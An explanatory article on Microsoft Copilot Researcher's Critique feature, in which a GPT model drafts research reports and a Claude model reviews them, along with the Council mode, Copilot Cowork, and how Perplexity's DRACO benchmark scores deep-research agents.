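# Critique in Microsoft Copilot's Researcher: Claude as reviewer of GPT's research drafts

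## What did Microsoft add to Copilot in March 2026?

On 30 March 2026, Microsoft announced Critique, a feature of Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that searches for sources and writes cited reports. When Critique is on, a GPT model from OpenAI drafts the report, and a Claude model from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reviews and revises the draft before the user sees it.

GPT and Claude are families of large language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by producing likely text piece by piece. This does not guarantee that the answer is true, and a model can write false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

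Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for work. Microsoft sold it as Microsoft 365 Copilot at the time of the launch and calls it Microsoft Copilot in later support pages. It works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and also has its own chat window. It can draw on the web and on the emails, files, meetings and chats that the user already has permission to open.

### Researcher and the Frontier program

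Microsoft (2025) introduced Researcher on 25 March 2025, a year before adding Critique. Researcher combined OpenAI's deep research model with Copilot's own search and coordinating software. Microsoft's suggested uses included writing a go-to-market strategy using a company's internal data alongside competitors' data from the web, and writing a client's quarterly report covering the work done so far and the latest market analysis. Researcher could also use data from outside business systems such as Salesforce and ServiceNow.

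Products like Researcher are called deep research agents. An ordinary chatbot answers in seconds, perhaps after a quick search. A deep research agent splits the question into steps, searches, reads what it finds, searches again based on that, and then writes a long report with citations. Microsoft's *6 surprising ways a new AI agent can help you crush it* explains that Copilot's chat and Researcher have access to the same information but reason over it differently. Researcher also takes longer. Microsoft's FAQ for the agent gives under five minutes for simple queries and 10 to 45 minutes for highly complex ones.

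Microsoft's technical account of Researcher gives the example of a user who asks how "Product P" performed in the fourth quarter compared with industry trends. Researcher first plans two subtasks: get the internal sales numbers, and find news or analysts' reports about the industry. It may ask the user to narrow the question to a region or a competitor. In the first round of research, it retrieves the quarterly sales report, which shows that one feature, "feature F", contributed to the growth in sales. The plan had no step about feature F, so Researcher changes it to spend the second round on that feature. After the last round, it consolidates the findings, draws conclusions and drafts a report that cites its sources.

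The 2025 announcement also introduced Microsoft's Frontier program, which gives customers early access to Copilot features still in development. Customers first got Researcher through Frontier, starting in April 2025. The distinction between Frontier and general availability matters for everything Microsoft announced in March 2026, because Frontier features are experimental and open to organisations that have enrolled to try them.

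### What can go wrong in a long report

The same example shows how a report can go wrong. Suppose the model misreads the sales report and credits feature F with growth that came from a price change. The second round of research then looks into feature F, and the finished report has a whole section on it that cites real documents but rests on one misreading. The report might also leave something out, such as a rival product that took half the market during the quarter. Or it might cite a real analysts' report for a figure that the analysts' report doesn't contain.

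That last fault is awkward because citations make such a report look trustworthy. A Copilot training course from Zeo, an outside publisher, warns students that a citation shows where a statement came from, but not whether Researcher read the source correctly.

A patient reader could catch most false claims and bad citations by opening every source. But people ask for these reports to save time, and Microsoft promotes Researcher as a quick way to get a report that would otherwise take hours or even weeks. Opening each source uses up some of the time saved, so many readers probably check a few citations, find them sound and trust the rest. Gaps are even harder to catch, because a missing fact has no citation to check, and a reader who already knew what was missing would have had less need of the report.

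Microsoft presented Critique as an answer to this. *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), Microsoft's notice to organisations' Copilot administrators, states that the company wanted to help teams review AI-generated research with more confidence and reduce rework before they use the results in business decisions. The automatic review strengthens a draft's structure and completeness, favours reputable sources and ties key statements to clear citations. Microsoft wrote that the review would "ensure" that key statements have such grounding, but the method can't guarantee this by itself because a second language model can also make mistakes.

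### The announcement of 30 March

Microsoft published two posts about the new features that day. The main one, *Copilot Cowork*, was mostly about a different product, an agent that carries out office tasks, and covered Critique in its second half. Microsoft explained that Critique separates generation from evaluation by having one model plan the task and write the first draft, and a second refine it, "acting as an expert reviewer before the final report is produced." Microsoft also said that Researcher now scored 13.8% higher on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks.

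The second post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), was by a Microsoft employee and was more technical. It contrasted Critique with the common arrangement in which a single model plans, finds sources, synthesizes and writes. According to the post, Critique gives evaluation as much weight as generation, which results in a better report. The post also introduced Council, a separate mode in which GPT and Claude each write a full report and another model compares the two.

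Microsoft did not say in either post which company's model drafts and which reviews, mentioning only "models from Frontier labs including Anthropic and OpenAI". Its public product roadmap entry, *Critique in Researcher* (2026), has GPT drafting and Claude reviewing. Jared Spataro, chief marketing officer for Microsoft's AI at Work division, also said that "GPT drafts, Claude reviews for accuracy, completeness, and citation integrity", as quoted in The AI Economy's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Cowork to Frontier Program, Upgrades Researcher With Multi-Model Intelligence* (2026). Microsoft may have kept the posts vague on purpose, since it expected the roles to become reversible later.

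Nicole Herskowitz, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft 365 and Copilot, told Reuters that customers already liked having models from different vendors in Copilot, and that Microsoft was now going further so that "customers actually get the benefits of the models working together". Critique has two vendors' models contribute to the same report, whereas previously users could mostly just choose which model to use for a task.

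Herskowitz also expected the approach to limit hallucinations, make the output more reliable and speed up users' work. A second model's review adds a step, so the report is unlikely to arrive sooner. Users save time only if they spend less of it checking and correcting the report, and Microsoft gave no measurements of that in its two posts.

Most of the press coverage followed Microsoft's description closely. GeekWire described Claude as assessing and correcting GPT's work, and saw the feature as a blend of Microsoft's old AI partnership and its new one. The AI Economy called Claude the auditor of GPT's work and thought the check would give workers peace of mind. "Auditor" is slightly misleading, because an auditor reports on accounts but leaves corrections to whoever prepared them, while Claude rewrites the draft before the user receives it.

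Some reports contained errors. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft accelerates agentic automation with Copilot Cowork for complex workflows* (2026) said that users could already reverse the roles and have Claude draft while GPT checked. Reuters, GeekWire and The AI Economy all reported this as something Microsoft expected to offer later, and The AI Economy quoted Spataro saying so, so SiliconANGLE almost certainly mistook a plan for a feature. The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* presented Researcher as a new agent, although Microsoft had introduced it a year before.

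### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft led its main post with Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks rather than producing reports as Researcher does. The user describes the result they want, and Cowork draws up a plan and works through it in the background across Outlook, Teams, Excel and other Microsoft 365 programs. It shows its progress at checkpoints, where the user can change course or stop it.

Microsoft had unveiled Cowork three weeks earlier, on 9 March. The examples in that first post, also titled *Copilot Cowork*, suggest the scale of the tasks it is meant to handle. Cowork can review a crowded calendar, ask the user about their priorities, propose which meetings to decline or move, and make the changes once the user approves. For a customer meeting, it can collect material from email and files, schedule preparation time, and produce a briefing document, a supporting analysis and a slide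 deck. Asked to research a company, it gathers earnings reports, regulatory filings and news, and returns a memo with citations and an Excel workbook.

The technology came from Anthropic, which had released its own agent, Claude Cowork, in mid-January 2026. Spataro confirmed that Copilot Cowork used Claude for its reasoning and also used Claude Cowork's "agentic harness", the software around a model that lets it operate other programs and limits what it may do (Kahn, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI*, Fortune). The two products differed mainly in where they ran. Claude Cowork ran on the user's own device, while Copilot Cowork ran in the cloud, within the customer's tenant (the separate Microsoft 365 environment that each organisation has), where the organisation's existing permissions and security rules applied. Spataro called this "a feature, not a bug",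 and argued that Anthropic's local version lacked access to company data in the cloud and raised security concerns when many employees used it. Spataro had a commercial interest in the comparison, but a company that already keeps its email and documents with Microsoft would have practical reasons to prefer an agent that works in the same place.

On 9 March, only a limited set of customers could try Cowork, in what Microsoft called a research preview. On 30 March, Microsoft opened it to organisations in the Frontier program, which gives some customers features before their general release. This was not yet general availability, which Microsoft's notice to administrators that day, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), said the company would communicate "at a later date". At least one later report, Neowin's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing*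 (2026), nevertheless says Microsoft announced "general availability" to Frontier customers on 30 March. Microsoft's notice also listed limits typical of a preview. Cowork worked only in English and needed the user's explicit approval before it sent messages, changed meetings, or edited or moved files.

Microsoft made Cowork generally available on 16 June 2026 (*Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, 2026). By then, according to the company, more than half of the Fortune 500 were using it. Customers still needed a Copilot subscription for each user, but they now also paid for Cowork by use, at one US cent per "Copilot Credit" for pay-as-you-go customers. The number of credits depends on the model, the information retrieved, the tools called and the running time. In March, Microsoft had turned Cowork on by default for eligible Frontier organisations outside the European Union. Once it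 charged by use, it left Cowork off until an administrator enabled it.

Microsoft also compared the cost of Copilot Cowork with that of Claude Cowork, the product it had built on. In 125 tests over 12 prompts, with both agents using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, it found Copilot Cowork 30 to 40% cheaper per prompt than Claude Cowork connected to Microsoft 365. Microsoft designed and ran the tests itself. It calculated its own costs from internal logs and Anthropic's from public API prices, so a customer with a different contract could see a different gap.

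Microsoft later expanded Cowork beyond Claude. At general release it ran on Anthropic's models, but Frontier customers could choose OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Microsoft promised its own cheaper model, Cowork 1, within weeks. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft (2026) brought Cowork and Copilot's chat together on one starting page and said that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 used Cowork.

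Cowork and Critique are easy to confuse because Microsoft announced them in the same post and both depend on Claude. Cowork and Researcher can both produce a cited research memo, but Microsoft introduced Critique only for Researcher. In its March and June announcements about Cowork, Microsoft did not describe a second model that reviews the memo before the user gets it.

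## How does a draft pass from GPT to Claude?

Microsoft added Critique to the end of Researcher's existing research process, which *Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Anand, 2025) described a year before Critique launched. Gaurav Anand, a corporate vice president in Microsoft 365 engineering, also wrote Critique's technical launch post, under the username gauravanand.

### How GPT produces the draft

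GPT plans the task using the request and what Copilot can find out about the user's work. This context also helps it ask better clarifying questions. In Anand's example, a user writes "Help me learn more about Olympus". Researcher identifies Olympus as an internal AI project that the user's team intends to rely on, so it can ask whether the user cares more about the underlying research or integration.

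The research then runs in rounds of three steps, which Anand calls Reason, Retrieve and Review. GPT picks a subtask and works out which details are missing. It searches for them in the user's files or on the web. Then it checks what it found against the original request and saves the useful parts to a "scratch pad". Early searches are broad and shallow, and GPT uses the results to choose where to look more closely. It can open a document, scroll through it and find text inside it. In Microsoft's internal tests, Researcher needed 30 to 50% more rounds to cover questions about a company's own data as well as it covered questions about the public web.

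Later rounds usually add less than earlier ones, and Researcher uses this to decide when to stop. Anand writes ΔI<sub>j</sub> for the new insights gained in round j. The research ends at round m when ΔI<sub>m</sub> falls below a small threshold, ε. Anand doesn't explain how Researcher measures insights. The rule also depends only on what the searches find, so if the plan left out an important question, the research can end before that question is answered.

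GPT then writes the draft. Before Critique, this draft was the finished report. Anand credited Researcher's accuracy to its ability to double-check facts, but the same model did both the checking and the writing.

Anand's account describes the 2025 version, which ran on a research model that OpenAI had built from o3. Microsoft has not since published an equally detailed description of the drafting stage. However, in the launch post for Critique, gauravanand describes the drafting model as doing the same planning, repeated retrieval and writing, so the basic process has probably stayed the same.

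### What Claude checks

Claude reviews the draft against a rubric. Gauravanand names three parts of it: source reliability, completeness, and the grounding of claims in evidence. Microsoft has not published the detailed criteria, so the examples below only illustrate what each part might cover.

The reviewer favours reputable sources that suit the subject and that a reader can verify. If a draft on a drug's side effects relies on a shop that sells the drug, Claude should prefer the medicines regulator. This preference matters because organisations have little control over which websites Researcher uses. According to Microsoft's FAQ, administrators can turn off web search entirely but can't block or allow particular sites.

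Reputation is much less helpful with a company's own files. In the early evaluation that Anand reported, Researcher cited about ten sources per answer. It cited a web page in 58.5% of answers and an email in 55.4%, and drew on a meeting transcript in 33.8%. An email's value as a source usually depends on whether it is still current and whether the sender was in a position to know. Microsoft has not explained how the reviewer would judge that.

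To judge completeness, the reviewer considers whether the report does what the user asked, with "relevant and unique insights". Suppose the user wants three suppliers compared on price and delivery time, and the draft gives delivery times for only two. Claude can find that gap by comparing the draft with the request. A gap the user didn't know to ask about, such as a lawsuit against one of the suppliers, is harder to find. Claude must know enough about the subject to suspect that something is missing, and then needs a source to fill the gap.

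The reviewer checks grounding by requiring a precise citation to a reliable source for every key claim. If GPT writes that a market grew by 12% and cites a research firm's home page, Claude should instead cite the report that contains the figure, or else soften or delete the claim. Gauravanand calls this standard "conservative". It could lead Claude to remove a true and useful statement that GPT failed to cite. Microsoft doesn't define which claims count as key.

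Claude can check that a claim has a precise citation by reading the draft, but it needs the text of the cited source to check that the source supports the claim.

### Editor or second author?

Gauravanand writes that the review strengthens the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", but in the next sentence describes the reviewer as producing "an enhanced report". These statements are hard to reconcile, because a model that writes the final text is at least partly its author.

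Perhaps Microsoft means that Claude works as an editor. It would reorganise the report, tighten the wording, cut weak claims and improve the citations, but leave the research to GPT. This reading fits gauravanand's remark that the citations improved in the tests mainly because Critique made better use of existing sources, rather than adding more.

But gauravanand also credits Critique with finding missing angles and closing gaps in coverage, and Microsoft measured its largest gain in breadth and depth of analysis. Closing a gap in coverage requires additional material, which editing alone can't supply. Claude could run new searches or draw on what it learned in training, though it would then still need a source to satisfy the grounding rule. It could also use documents that GPT retrieved but neglected. This last possibility would explain both of gauravanand's remarks well, but it requires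 Claude to receive GPT's notes as well as the draft, and Microsoft has not said that it does.

Gauravanand compares the review to those in academic and professional research. In academic peer review, however, the author revises the paper and can dispute the referee's comments. Microsoft describes no such exchange between Claude and GPT, and no further check on Claude's revised text. If Claude misreads a sound passage and "corrects" it, the mistake goes straight to the user.

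### An illustration: 40 delivery vans

The following request, its sources and its figures are invented. An operations manager at a grocery company asks Researcher whether the company should replace its 40 diesel delivery vans with electric ones next year, and how the running costs and winter range would compare.

GPT asks whether the company would buy or lease the vans, and the manager answers that it would lease them. GPT plans to look up the company's present costs, the running costs of electric vans, and their range in cold weather. It finds in the fleet spreadsheet that the diesel vans cost 20p a mile to run and that the longest daily route is 110 miles. It takes a figure of 15p a mile for electric vans from a trade association's report. It then finds a van dealer's blog, which puts the loss of range in winter at only 5%, and an independent road test in which a suitable van covered 150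 miles in summer and 105 in winter. Further searches add little, so GPT stops searching and writes its draft.

The draft recommends the switch but has three faults. Its range section relies on the dealer's 5% figure, while the road test appears only in a table near the end. Its summary claims a 40% cut in running costs and cites the trade association, although a fall from 20p to 15p is a cut of 25%. It also doesn't cover whether the depot's electricity supply could charge 40 vans overnight, because GPT's plan had no step about charging.

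| Fault in the draft | What Claude could do with the draft alone | What Claude would need sources or a new search for |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer's 5% loss of range | Use the road test instead, and warn that the longest route exceeds the van's winter range | Find tests of other vans, to see whether a loss of 30% is typical |
| The 40% saving | Replace it with 25%, which follows from the draft's own figures | Open the trade association's report to confirm the 15p and look for the 40% |
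| Nothing about charging | State that the report doesn't cover charging and that the manager should look into it before signing a lease | Search the company's files for the depot's supply, and the web for the cost of a larger connection |

Claude could undermine the recommendation using only what is in the draft. It would be enough to move the road test into the section on range, since a van that manages 105 miles in winter can't complete a 110-mile route without recharging. If GPT had left the road test out of the draft, Claude could have marked the dealer's claim as doubtful but would have had nothing to replace it with.

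A correction like the one to the saving can make a report more convincing without making it true. Suppose GPT misread the trade association's report, and the 15p was for small cars. The corrected figure of 25% would also be wrong, but it would now agree with every other number in the draft, so only someone who opened the source would find the mistake.

Claude's completeness criterion requires a section on charging, but its grounding rule doesn't allow one without sources. If Claude can't search, the best it can do is tell the manager that the question is open. The danger is that it instead writes a plausible paragraph and cites a source already in the draft, even though that source may have little to do with charging.

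### What Microsoft has not disclosed

How much of this Claude can do therefore depends heavily on whether it can open GPT's sources or run its own searches. Microsoft has not said whether it can, and its support page for Critique states only that Claude gives the report "a second reasoning pass". Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains that users can also have Claude write a report without GPT, so Microsoft has already connected Claude to Researcher's search and is unlikely to face a technical obstacle to letting the reviewer use it. Microsoft might still withhold search from the reviewer to save time or money.

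The number of rounds is uncertain too. "A second reasoning pass" suggests that Claude reviews the draft once. Gauravanand writes of "a powerful feedback loop", which could mean that the draft returns to GPT, but the steps in the post go only from GPT to Claude to the user.

Microsoft has not named the versions of GPT and Claude that Critique uses. The launch post mentions GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but in other roles. GPT-5.2 scored the reports in Microsoft's benchmark test, and Claude Opus 4.6 ran inside a competing product from Perplexity. If Microsoft replaced either of Critique's models, a user might notice better or worse reports without knowing why.

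Users probably don't see what Claude changed. Microsoft tells users in its general instructions for Researcher that they can watch the agent work and will then get a structured report with citations, which they can edit or share. It doesn't mention a marked-up draft or a list of changes there or on the Critique page. A user could run the same request again with GPT alone and compare the two reports, but GPT would search and write afresh, so some of the differences would have nothing to do with Claude.

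This matters to organisations that have to account for their decisions. Jain, an analyst quoted in an article on longform.social, expected systems like this to create a larger audit trail, because compliance teams would have to follow the initial draft, the critique and the final output. They can only do so if Microsoft gives them the draft and the critique. According to Microsoft's FAQ, administrators and compliance tools can't directly read the content of Researcher sessions by default. *Dual‑Model Researcher* (Berry, 2026), a report for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, likewise found that Researcher still lacked the controls and reporting that large organisations need. Berry thought the multi-model modes might make first drafts more reliable, but still considered expert review and source validation essential.

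Microsoft also hasn't published how much time or computing the review adds. In the comments under the launch post, a reader asked how Critique would affect the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The reader was concerned about the environmental impact, since customers pay for Researcher by the month and not by the token. At a minimum, Claude has to read GPT's draft and write a revised version, so the models between them write the report twice. If Claude also opens the ten or so sources in a typical report, it may read far more text than the draft contains. Jain expected both cost and delay to rise, because one question can trigger many calls to the models. Microsoft's published estimate of Researcher's response times predates Critique, so it doesn't show the difference.

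Microsoft later revised its notice to administrators in April 2026 and its roadmap entry in August, but neither update settled these points. The later support pages explicitly describe the division of labour between GPT and Claude but add almost nothing about how the review works.

### Council keeps the two reports apart

In Council, Researcher gives the same question to GPT and Claude at the same time, and each researches and writes its own report without reviewing the other's work. A model that gauravanand calls a "dedicated judge model" then compares the reports and writes a summary. Microsoft has not said which company supplies this model.

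Microsoft calls the summary a "cover letter" in its notice to administrators. It sets out where the reports agree, where they diverge, and anything that only one of them contributes. Gauravanand adds that the reports may diverge on the size of a figure, or in how they frame or interpret the same facts. Microsoft states on its support page for Council that Researcher preserves both reports in full and leaves the user to choose one or combine them, so Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* isn't quite right to describe the judge as merging the two answers.

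Suppose the operations manager had used Council for the question about vans. For the loss of range in winter, GPT's report might give the dealer's figure of 5%, and Claude's might give the road test's figure of 30%. The cover letter should point out the conflict, and the manager could then check both sources and judge which deserved more trust. In Critique, Claude would settle the conflict during the review. The manager would get the right figure with less reading if Claude chose correctly, but might never learn that another figure existed if it chose wrongly.

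Microsoft (2026) promotes Council on its roadmap as a way to see "consensus vs. conflict" before high-stakes decisions, and this seems to be its main advantage over Critique. Critique's sequential review could also show disagreement if Microsoft had Claude attach a short note listing the claims it changed or removed, with its reasons. This would give users some of Council's openness without a second full report to read.

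Council also has weaknesses. The user has to read two long reports and a summary, and Researcher has to do the research twice. Neither model corrects the other, so GPT's mistaken 40% saving would stay in its report. The judge might point out the mistake if Claude's report gave a different saving, but it would find no divergence if both reports left out charging. The judge can also misread the reports, though the user can check it against both.

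Office Watch argues that a finding is more credible when both models reach it independently. This is generally true, but agreement is easy to overrate because the models work from the same company files and the same web. If both found the dealer's blog and agreed on 5%, the manager would have one weak source cited twice. Before relying on an agreement, a user should check whether the two reports cite different evidence for it.

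Critique is more convenient for someone who needs a single document and plans to check its main claims anyway. For an expensive decision such as leasing 40 vans, the extra reading Council requires is probably worth it, because the manager can start by checking the points where the reports differ.

### Can GPT review Claude's drafts?

Microsoft gave few details of its plan to let the two models swap roles. "We expect this workflow to be bidirectional in the future," the company said, as quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft’s Researcher AI Agent Can Now Make GPT and Claude Models Work*. In the technical launch post, gauravanand wrote only that the design offers "clear optionality across generator and reviewer roles".

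Microsoft does not appear to have released a version in which GPT reviews Claude's drafts as of late November 2026. On its roadmap, Microsoft (2026) still describes Critique as GPT drafting and Claude reviewing, and lists even that version as in development, with general availability planned for December. The support page gives the roles in the same order. Users can choose Claude alone to do the research, but Microsoft doesn't offer a GPT review with that option.

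Reversing the roles would also require new tests. Gauravanand describes the drafting model as optimised for exploration and synthesis, and the reviewer as focused on validating claims and improving structure and presentation. A model that is good at one of these jobs may be worse at the other, and Microsoft's published benchmark results for Critique come from the version in which Claude reviews GPT.

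## How does the DRACO benchmark score a research report?

Microsoft tested Critique with DRACO (Deep Research Accuracy, Completeness and Objectivity), a benchmark made by Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and sells its own deep research agent. Perplexity released DRACO in early February 2026 together with an upgrade to that agent (Çıtak, 2026, *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration*).

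DRACO has 100 research tasks, each with a rubric that lists what a good report should contain and what it should avoid. The agent under test writes a report on each task. A separate language model, called the judge, then decides whether the report matches each item on the rubric.

### Where the tasks came from

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Perplexity built the benchmark from requests to its own agent. The company drew 1,000 difficult requests in English from September and October 2025. A request counted as difficult if the user gave the answer a thumbs-down or otherwise reacted badly to it. This is a rough measure, since users can also dislike an answer for being slow or badly laid out.

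A language model rewrote the requests to remove personal information and ambiguity, so that no human analyst saw the originals. Perplexity then expanded them by adding context, such as the user's profession or the sources to consult, and by widening the scope to more years, companies or countries. For example, a question about the pay of Google's chief executive became a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple.

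Some requests changed a great deal. One began as little more than a string of keywords about the industrial automation market and became a request for the market's size in Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, the government policies that raised demand, the contracts that Siemens and ABB won in two development projects, and four practical lessons for a sales rep.

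The expansion makes marking fairer, because experts can more easily agree on what a complete answer to a precise request includes. But few people type such precise requests, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have over-specified the tasks. The expansion also means that DRACO doesn't test whether an agent asks good clarifying questions, and asking such questions is the first thing Researcher does with a vague request.

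A language model next filtered out requests that were too easy, too open-ended or too subjective to mark. Perplexity picked 100 of the rest, matching the mix of subjects its users ask about, and had in-house experts review them. The tasks cover ten domains, including finance, law, medicine, technology and shopping, and require sources from 40 countries. One task, which Steel.dev quotes on its page about the benchmark, is to identify who designed three treehouses shown at Longwood Gardens in 2008 and find a source from the time that describes how the designer built them.

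Other benchmarks start from experts' questions rather than users' requests. For *DeepResearch Bench*, specialists in 22 fields wrote 100 PhD-level tasks. DRACO's tasks are probably closer to what an office worker would ask Researcher, even after all the rewriting.

### What the rubrics reward

Perplexity worked with The LLM Data Company to recruit 26 experts, including medical professionals, lawyers, financial analysts and software engineers. For each task, one expert drafted a rubric with a language model's help, usually in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert reviewed it. Perplexity then ran its own agent on the task. If the agent scored above 90%, the first expert had to revise the task or the rubric, which happened with about 45% of tasks. In a final review, another expert and an AI specialist sent back about 10% of the rubrics.

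The finished rubrics have an average of 39.3 criteria per task, on four axes:

| Axis | Criteria per task | Share of all criteria | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 52% | 20.1 | 0.4 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | 22% | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Presentation quality | 5.6 | 14% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Citation quality | 4.8 | 12% | 3.9 | 0.9 |

A positive criterion describes something the report should do, such as state a particular fact, and has a weight of up to 20 points. A negative criterion describes a fault, such as making unsupported claims, and its weight is a penalty. Penalties outside medicine are typically 10 to 25 points, but a dangerous medical recommendation can lose the report 500 points.

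The factual accuracy axis has almost no negative criteria, so it mostly measures whether a report contains the facts the experts were looking for, and much less whether the rest of the report is true. An agent that invents a figure no expert thought of loses no points unless a more general penalty applies.

Longer reports have more chances to include a listed fact, but length didn't guarantee a high score in Perplexity's tests. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research wrote almost 25,000 tokens per report and scored 52.1%, while Perplexity's best system wrote about 8,800 and scored 70.5%.

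### From verdicts to a score

The judge marks each criterion MET or UNMET and gives a short reason. For a negative criterion, MET is bad news, because it means that the report has the fault. If w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of criterion i, and v<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the judge marks it MET and 0 otherwise, then:

raw score = Σ v<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>

normalized score = 100% × max(0, min(1, raw score ÷ sum of the positive weights))

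The main result is the normalized score, the share of available points a report keeps after penalties, limited to between 0% and 100%. An agent's overall score is its average normalized score over the 100 tasks. Because of the 0% floor, a disastrous medical report can't cancel out points earned on the other 99 tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also report a pass rate, which ignores the weights:

pass rate = 100% × (positive criteria MET + negative criteria UNMET) ÷ number of criteria

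The invented request about 40 delivery vans shows how the two measures differ. Suppose its rubric gives 20 points for stating a suitable van's winter range from an independent test. It gives 10 points each for comparing the cost per mile of diesel and electric vans, stating the longest daily route, and saying whether the depot can charge the vans overnight. It also deducts 25 points for overstating the saving in running costs.

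GPT's draft earns 40 points for meeting the first three positive criteria, but it doesn't cover charging. The penalty for its false claim of a 40% saving reduces its score to 15 out of 50.

| Version of the report | Raw score | Normalized score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT's draft | 15 of 50 | 30% | 60% |
| Section on charging added | 25 of 50 | 50% | 80% |
| False saving removed | 40 of 50 | 80% | 80% |
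| Both changes | 50 of 50 | 100% | 100% |

Removing the false claim raises the normalized score by 50 points, while adding the missing section raises it by 20. Either change raises the pass rate by 20 points. A reviewer that is good at deleting errors would therefore look better on normalized score than on pass rate, if the rubric penalizes those errors.

The draft also relied on a dealer's claim that vans lose only 5% of their range in winter, which this rubric doesn't penalize. If the false saving were removed, the report would score 80% but still recommend vans that can't finish the longest route in winter.

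A single correction changes a real score much less, because real rubrics are longer. If the 35 or so positive criteria in an average task were worth 10 points each, removing a 25-point penalty would raise the task's score by about 7 percentage points.

### The judge changes the result

Perplexity used Google's Gemini-3-Pro as its main judge, and repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Sonnet-4.5. The normalized scores, in percent, were:

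| System tested | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini-3-Pro as judge | Sonnet-4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent with Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity's agent with Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's o3 Deep Research | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |
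| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 25.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

A DRACO score means little unless the reader knows which model judged the report. The same Perplexity system scored 50.4% with one judge and 75.5% with another. GPT-5.2, which Microsoft later used to test Critique, gave every system its lowest score.

The top four systems ranked in the same order under all three judges. Zhong and colleagues describe the ranking as stable across judges, but o3 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini-3-Pro as judge and lost to it by 9.3 with Sonnet-4.5. Sonnet and Opus are both Anthropic models, and judges may favour models related to them. The gaps between systems also changed with the judge. Perplexity's Opus 4.5 version led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.4 points with Gemini-3-Pro, but by less than one point with either of the other judges.

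Gemini-3-Pro's grading was consistent. When it judged the reports five times, the standard deviation of each system's overall score was less than half a point. But it could have made the same mistakes each time, so this consistency doesn't show that its grades are right.

Perplexity chose Gemini-3-Pro as the judge partly on the basis of an internal study of how well judge models matched human graders, though the DRACO paper warns that the judges may not match experts' preferences in every domain. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, reports that its own automated evaluator agreed with 69 of 80 preferences (86%) from people who compared pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. That is fairly good agreement, but an evaluator that disagrees with people about one time in seven could easily misjudge a narrow lead.

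### Scores since March 2026

Nobody can repeat Perplexity's main test with the same judge, because Gemini-3-Pro is no longer available. Anthropic uses Opus 4.6 instead, with the original rubrics, formula and judge prompt, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Perplexity's headline figures.

Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard that names the judge for each result. These are its main entries from after Microsoft's launch of Critique, up to June 2026:

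| System | Score | Judge | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86.4% | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.6% | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.4% | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax M3 | 73.2% | Opus 4.6 | MiniMax |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | OpenRouter |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | OpenRouter |

The highest score, 86.4%, is almost 16 points above Perplexity's best in February. Some of that gain is surely real progress, but Anthropic tested its own models with its own judge, and a model's score can vary widely between tests. Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's test and 58.8% in one by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Steel.dev attributes the difference to the judge, but the testers may also have given the model different search tools or settings.

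Fable 5's 65.3% isn't directly comparable with the 70.5% of Perplexity's February system, because different judges graded them. OpenRouter also scored Fable 5 on only 93 tasks, because Fable 5's content filters blocked the other seven.

Smaller details of the test can also affect the score. Anthropic used to have its models put tags around the report, and it graded only the text between them. At high reasoning effort, the models sometimes left the tags out, so complete reports scored as though they were empty. Anthropic now has the model save its report to a file and grades the file.

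Anthropic has since tested Opus 5 and, according to a later system card, Fable 5.1 on DRACO. For both models, it charted the results against cost but did not state the scores in the text.

### Perplexity came first in its own test

Perplexity's agent scored highest on all four axes and in all ten domains. Perplexity also designed the test, which is a reason to suspect bias, but two features of the design count against deliberate bias. The tasks came from requests that had gone badly for Perplexity's own users, and the experts revised any task on which Perplexity's agent scored above 90%. Perplexity set no such limit for its competitors, so the revisions should, if anything, have lowered its own score relative to theirs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's judge models also ranked Perplexity's agent first.

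Perplexity may still have had an advantage. The tasks reflect what its customers ask for, and it presumably builds its agent for them. Some of its rivals were also not at their best. The OpenAI research models dated from June 2025, and Claude ran as an ordinary model with search and code tools because Anthropic didn't offer its research mode to outside developers.

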